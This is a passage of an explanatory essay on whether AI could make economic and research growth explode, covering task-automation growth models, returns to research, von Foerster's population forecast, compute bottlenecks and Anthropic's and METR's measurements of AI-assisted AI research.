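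In the faster run, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can ever do. In a later run, presented in Jones's May talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

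Each run has three possible endings. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people always have to do some small share of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, 0.5 per cent a year in the model. In the intermediate case, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the slower run, nobody could tell the three endings apart for the next 75 years.

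For the in-between case, a single number, Φ (phi), determines whether growth explodes. It is approximately

Φ = (people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

If Φ is above one, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Φ is about 0.98 (0.95 in the full model) if the automation rate is 1.7 per cent, people improve by 0.5 per cent and output grows by 3 per cent. It is a little over 2 with the computer industry's automation rate of about 4 per cent.

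The slower run lies very close to the threshold. By this formula, an automation rate of 1.75 per cent instead of 1.7 would cross it, and ChatGPT's estimates can't be that precise. In the January slides, Φ was 1.40 and the slower run exploded as well, after 178 years by a simplified calculation. But the forecast for 2060 changed much less. In January, people were 19 per cent richer than with steady growth, compared with 13 per cent in March. As long as machines take over tasks at their historical pace, the model's forecasts are fairly stable for the next few decades but very unstable for the distant future.

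Infinite income is impossible. The model leaves out land, energy and waste heat, so, as with Roodman's projection for 2047, something missing from the model must have limited growth by the date when income becomes infinite. The faster run also begins in 2020, and its growth rate should already be above 5 per cent. American output grew by between 2 and 3 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. If the whole economy does come to behave like the computer industry, it will do so later than in the faster run.

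Other economists have forecast only the next ten years. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's numbers and estimated 0.7 points, which would be a large increase for an economy whose TFP has grown by 1.2 per cent a year.

Jones (2026), in the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, stresses that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate, and perhaps AI won't change it either. Jones suggests that each big invention may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI could maintain the 2 per cent rate for another few decades. Still, he thinks that an acceleration is distinctly possible and that AI will change the world more between 2015 and 2045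 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

He also points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but not the harm. Large gains require machines to take over almost every link in the chain, but breaking one link is enough to do damage. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to catch up.

### Will people remain the weak links?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that AI could speed up growth about tenfold, to around 30 per cent a year. Doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output, and if new ideas arrive as well, output more than doubles. This hasn't led to explosive growth in modern economies because people can't use extra output to manufacture more workers. AI workers would run on chips, which people can manufacture, so extra output could buy more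 AI workers, which would produce more output and more ideas.

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be very confident of it. They considered nine objections, including bottlenecks in production, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. The questions they left open included physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation.

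This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes once machines can do everything. The dispute is about how long the last human tasks will remain. Growth might explode even if a few of them last. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's faster run behaves much the same way when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

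Jones and Tonetti's model may also describe AI badly. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that its equations contain nothing specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines equally at every task, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. This is true, but companies have always had those reasons, and machines still took over only about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, a rate that already reflects whatever effort went into the hardest tasks.

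Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a third input, next to capital and labour. But the model already treats a machine as a full replacement for a person within each task, so digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, which amounts to faster automation.

Coey also makes a more damaging suggestion, that AI could make people better at the tasks machines cannot do. The model leaves this out because it assigns each task either to people or to machines. But a nurse with an AI assistant may look after more patients, even if no machine can replace the nurse. Jones and Tonetti assumed that people improve at 0.5 per cent a year, a figure they chose by "introspection". If AI raised that rate to 2 per cent, growth in an economy with permanent weak links would settle at 2 per cent instead of 0.5. Coey admits that suggesting extensions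 is much easier than building a model that includes them.

Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes the pace. Its author expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. On this view σ, which describes how strongly human tasks hold back the rest, hardly matters because there will soon be no important human tasks. The remaining weak links would be things like energy.

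That forecast requires automation to go much faster than it has in the past. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, people still did 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 1 per cent by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining human tasks every year, compared with 2 per cent historically. The blog's main evidence is METR's chart of time horizons, which the blogger extends to physical work. But METR's tasks are mostly computer work, so the chart is weak evidence about robots.

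Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human tasks include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Jones also mentions that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the robot-car races of 2005. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) goes further and treats some physical tasks as permanent bottlenecks. In its model, people keep working even with unlimited computing power, provided that at least one essential physical task would be infinitely expensive to automate. Nothing in the model supports the assumption that such a task exists, and the fact that evolution produced humans who can rewire a house suggests that a machine could be built to do the same at finite expense.

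More information about AI capabilities might not settle the argument, because people who agree about METR's chart can still expect very different economic growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and found that they disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Differences over how fast AI will progress mattered less.

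### Looking for an acceleration in the data

William Nordhaus, the economist who calculated the efficiency of candles and early lamps, tried to test directly whether explosive economic growth was approaching. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked what economic statistics should look like if computing could increasingly replace other inputs. If so, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, capital should receive a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital.

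Most of the tests came out negative. Productivity growth, for example, had not sped up. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that extending the trends put a growth explosion after 2100. The data end before ChatGPT was released.

One test can be roughly updated with Jones and Tonetti's figures, which put capital's share of American business income at 33 per cent in 2000 and 42 per cent in 2023. At that pace, the share would take about another 150 years to reach 100 per cent.

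However, their model shows that this test could miss an explosion. In the in-between case, where the human share of tasks keeps shrinking, capital's share of income settles at about 36 per cent. Better machines make their tasks cheaper, which lowers capital's share, while the spread of machines to new tasks raises it, and the two effects cancel out. Growth still explodes in the faster run. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds instead that when tasks complement each other, the spread of automation outweighs the cheapening effect, so capital's share rises. Since the theories differ on what should happen to capital's share, a stable share is poor evidence that growth will not accelerate.

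Productivity growth is a more direct test, but it gives little warning. In Jones and Tonetti's faster run, growth rises by only about 2 percentage points in the first ten years, and a boom or recession can move American growth by that much in a single year.

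## Can automated research push the limits back?

Weak links and ceilings limit what people can do with the methods they have, but research can change the methods. LEDs took over when filaments couldn't get any hotter, and drillers learned to extract oil from shale. But people had to do that research, and the product they were improving rarely helped them do it much faster. The SR-71 flew at more than three times the speed of sound, but it didn't help engineers design a faster aircraft. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. If better AI speeds up AI research, growth could keep producing the means to get past its own limits. This is the strongest reason to think that automation won't level off as aircraft speeds did.

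The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the explosion is certain. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and a machine that is better at research may still have to wait for something else.

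### Fading, steady or explosive growth

Economists often describe research with the equation

dA/dt = S^λ × A^φ

Here A is the level of the technology. For AI software, A can stand for efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same capability. S is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi, not the capital Φ in Jones and Tonetti's model) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas and positive if old ideas help them find new ones.

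Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that S grows in proportion to A. Apart from a constant, the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(λ+φ)

and each doubling takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones add up as follows:

| λ + φ | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time to grow a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
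| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | about 2,500 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.31 years | 3.41 years |

Growth fades in the first case, even though machines do all the research and A never reaches a ceiling. It is exponential in the second case and hyperbolic in the third, where the formula reaches infinity after about 3.4 years.

λ and φ are hard to measure separately, so researchers usually estimate the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ). This is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. If φ is below one, r is above one exactly when λ + φ is above one.

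High returns to research are not enough to cause explosive growth. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip density doubled 21.5 times while research effort doubled 4.2 times, so each doubling of effort brought about 5 doublings of density (r ≈ 5). Chip density would have grown explosively if research effort had risen in proportion to it. But effort rose far more slowly, because engineers did most of the research and denser chips didn't increase the number of engineers.

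### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast was for a date this month. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot predicted in *Science* that the world's population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

Pearl and Reed had assumed that a growing population slows its own growth. Von Foerster and his students assumed the opposite for human beings. As IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) explains, they thought people were unusual because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population could then develop better technology, live better and grow faster still. They made the percentage growth rate rise almost in proportion to the population, which corresponds to λ + φ of about 2 in the research equation. The solution is

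population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until doomsday)^0.99

They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The typical error was about 7 per cent, and the best-fitting date was 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the population should have doubled by 1994, again by 2010 and again by about 2018.

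The table compares the formula with United Nations figures:

| Date | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 12 November 2026 | about 62,000 | about 8.3 |

The formula gives each person about two square metres of land on the last day before doomsday. The paper warned that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

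Von Foerster didn't expect this to happen. Time (1960) reported that he used the equation to draw attention to a warning and wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level, for example by heavily taxing families with more than two children.

The formula tracked world population well for thirty years. In the 1970s and 1980s it was closer than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, a list of follow-up work, includes a 1987 item from *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell below the formula's projection in about 1993.

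The feedback ended because prosperity stopped producing more people. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that the population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because parents chose to have more. As fewer children died, parents had fewer children, especially once they had contraception and lived in cities. The global fertility rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

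Technology kept improving, but the improvements stopped leading to more births. Nothing physical ran out, so anyone looking for the limit in the supply of food or land would have missed it. The break was also hard to see in the population totals, which didn't fall behind the formula until the 1990s, although the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s.

### What would break the loop in AI?

The equivalent in AI would be better software no longer leading to more research. Companies could choose to break this loop, much as parents chose to have fewer children. But parents lost little by having small families, whereas a company that cuts back its research may lose customers to a rival. Companies therefore seem less likely to break the loop unless they agree to do so together or governments require it.

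The loop could also break if AI improved mainly at software work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help make software more efficient, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Models learn best where a program can check the answer, so they might get much better at speeding up code while hardly improving at messier work. Software research would then accelerate without speeding up economic growth.

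Even within AI research, the feedback may speed up progress only temporarily. If AI helps to improve only one part of a system, progress stalls until somebody improves the other part. The stall need not be permanent, since better AI may be able to take over that part as well.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model around this possibility. In it, AI progress has two separate effects: each chip supplies more research, and the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks. Call that share h. If the other tasks became free and the researchers spread themselves over the remaining ones, total research would be proportional to

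1 ÷ h^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ close to zero, cutting h from 20 to 10 per cent doubles research output. With σ at 0.5, it quadruples it. Cheaper AI work eventually adds almost nothing if h stays the same, so the loop then depends on how quickly AI takes over the last human tasks. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

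### Are the returns to software research high enough?

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a paper on what would happen if AI took over AI research. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The research centre GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, defines an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less.

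The argument is that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but companies could add the equivalent of millions by copying an AI system and running the copies in parallel. Those AI researchers would then help build better successors. 董 reports the paper's figures in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report. Historical data from three areas of AI research give an r of about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI took over all the research and returns stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

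*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, similarly argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But estimates of r are difficult to interpret because computing power grew at the same time as research effort. If some of the measured progress came from having more chips, researchers with a fixed number of chips would achieve less than the estimates suggest.

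The paper describes an explosion as uncertain. According to InfoCom, the paper lists hardware limits, incomplete automation and diminishing returns as possible obstacles that could slow or prevent it. The paper recommends that governments place auditors inside AI companies and consider a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, similar to von Foerster's peoplo-stat.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop can already sustain itself. They call growth self-sustaining if it would speed up without any more human researchers or computing power. When AI supplies only part of the research effort, this requires

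returns to research × extra effort from better AI × extra capability from better software > 1

They set the first term to 1 because, in older estimates, software efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same amount.

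The middle term is the hardest to measure, so they calculated how large it would have to be for each doubling of software efficiency to arrive at least as quickly as the last. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate roughly doubles research effort.

The current figure seems to be below the threshold. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. Over roughly the same period, the company's best models gained 16 points, so productivity rose by about 9 per cent a point. To meet the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is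 only about 4 per cent a point.

However, the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on r. If r is 1.2 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 15 to 13 per cent. If r is 1.9, the upper figure in the September paper, the threshold falls to 8 per cent, which the engineers' estimate would just exceed but METR's lower estimate would not. So the two papers disagree less than their tone suggests. One is about the present loop, in which people still do much of the research, and the other is about what would follow if AI did all of it.

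Each new model probably also contributes more than the last. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over 16 points would not show any such increase. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

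### Will the researchers run out of chips?

A million automated researchers would have ideas faster than their company could test them. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, which uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. Automated researchers also run on chips, so adding more of them can leave fewer chips for experiments.

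How much this matters again depends on σ, here between thinking and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it with two models and got opposite results. In their baseline model, thinking and computing power were strong substitutes, so a company with more researchers could make do with fewer chips. In their second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was close to zero, so extra researchers achieved almost nothing without extra chips.

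In the second model, an experiment must be large compared with the latest AI models to be useful. If those AI models use five times as much computing power each year, a fixed number of chips can run only a fifth as many such experiments a year later. The first model would be closer to the truth if researchers could learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important advances helped large AI models far more than small ones, which suggests that small experiments can mislead. But researchers might learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, and AI could help with that.

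Suppose automation increases the number of researchers a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same. Research speeds up about 32-fold if λ is 0.5 and there is no shortage of computing power, but hardly at all if σ is zero and every chip is already in use.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are limited, particularly on computing power and wages, and Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. An AI company could get better evidence by giving its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

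A company can also buy more chips. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which allows better models. This economic loop could relieve the shortage, but it is slower than improving software because it requires building factories, power supplies and data centres. Construction can also meet opposition. Local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

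### What Anthropic's figures show

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its research AI does. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At least 90 per cent of the work involved AI as a collaborator or leader, and none had reached AL5.

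凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 groups. Claude then investigated how employees carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated them. The company thus used its own product to judge how much that product had contributed. Small errors could not explain the jump from 1 to 26 per cent, but a change in how AI judges the border between AL3 and AL4 could exaggerate it.

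If AI instantly completed the 26 per cent of research work that it leads, and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), even though that share has risen 26-fold from 1 per cent. The gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the tasks that AI leads.

Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Checking that code then became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

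In September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR later investigated, using data up to late October, and concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. That removes the most obvious alternative to help from AI, although METR called its explanation a guess. The result may also apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade, which would fit the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

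Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. His statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), also mentions METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

A doubling is large by the standards of earlier forecasts. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. But a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because a one-time contribution from AI could make research twice as fast without speeding it up any further.

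### How high is the software ceiling?

Even hyperbolic growth has to end, as it did for population, which stopped following the formula as the formula approached infinity. Some limits in AI software are close. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations. If a kernel uses half of what the chip can do, its efficiency can at most double. Other parts of the software have already improved far more. The computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

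The number of chips may set a ceiling too. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 100, improving the software from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. After that, better software achieves nothing until the company gets more chips. Doubling T would then raise the ceiling fourfold.

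A higher ceiling raises the level at which growth stops but delays the end of fast growth only slightly, and the delay is even shorter with a strong loop. In the table of doublings above, raising the ceiling from 1,000 to a million times the starting level adds ten years if growth is exponential, but only about five weeks if the loop is strong (λ + φ = 1.5).

The ceiling's height also determines how fast research can get. Suppose φ is 0.5. If r is 1.2, then λ + φ is 1.1, and the growth rate rises only as A^0.1, so improving the software 1,000-fold would double the pace of research. If r is 1.9, the same improvement makes research about 22 times as fast. But if the software can improve only tenfold, research gets less than three times as fast even with the higher r. (These figures leave out the initial jump from adding millions of AI researchers and the slowdown near the ceiling.) A feedback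 loop strong enough to sustain itself could therefore reach the ceiling before it sped up research much.

Acceleration in the data doesn't rule out a low ceiling either. If we add the logistic brake, the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(λ+φ) × (1 − A/K)

When λ + φ equals 1, this is an ordinary S-curve, and the percentage growth rate falls from the start. When λ + φ equals 1.5, the percentage growth rate rises until A reaches a third of the ceiling, and the inflection point comes at 60 per cent of the ceiling instead of half. The speed-up in METR's time horizons made nearby ceilings look unlikely if we assume a logistic curve, but if feedback is driving the speed-up, the ceiling could be as little as three times the present level.

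The Decoder reports that Anthropic considered whether its exponential curves are really S-curves, and thought this unlikely because no flattening was visible so far. The lack of flattening is weaker evidence when AI is helping to build AI, because the feedback loop that speeds up growth also hides an approaching limit. Researchers would learn more from measuring how much each part of the software can still improve.
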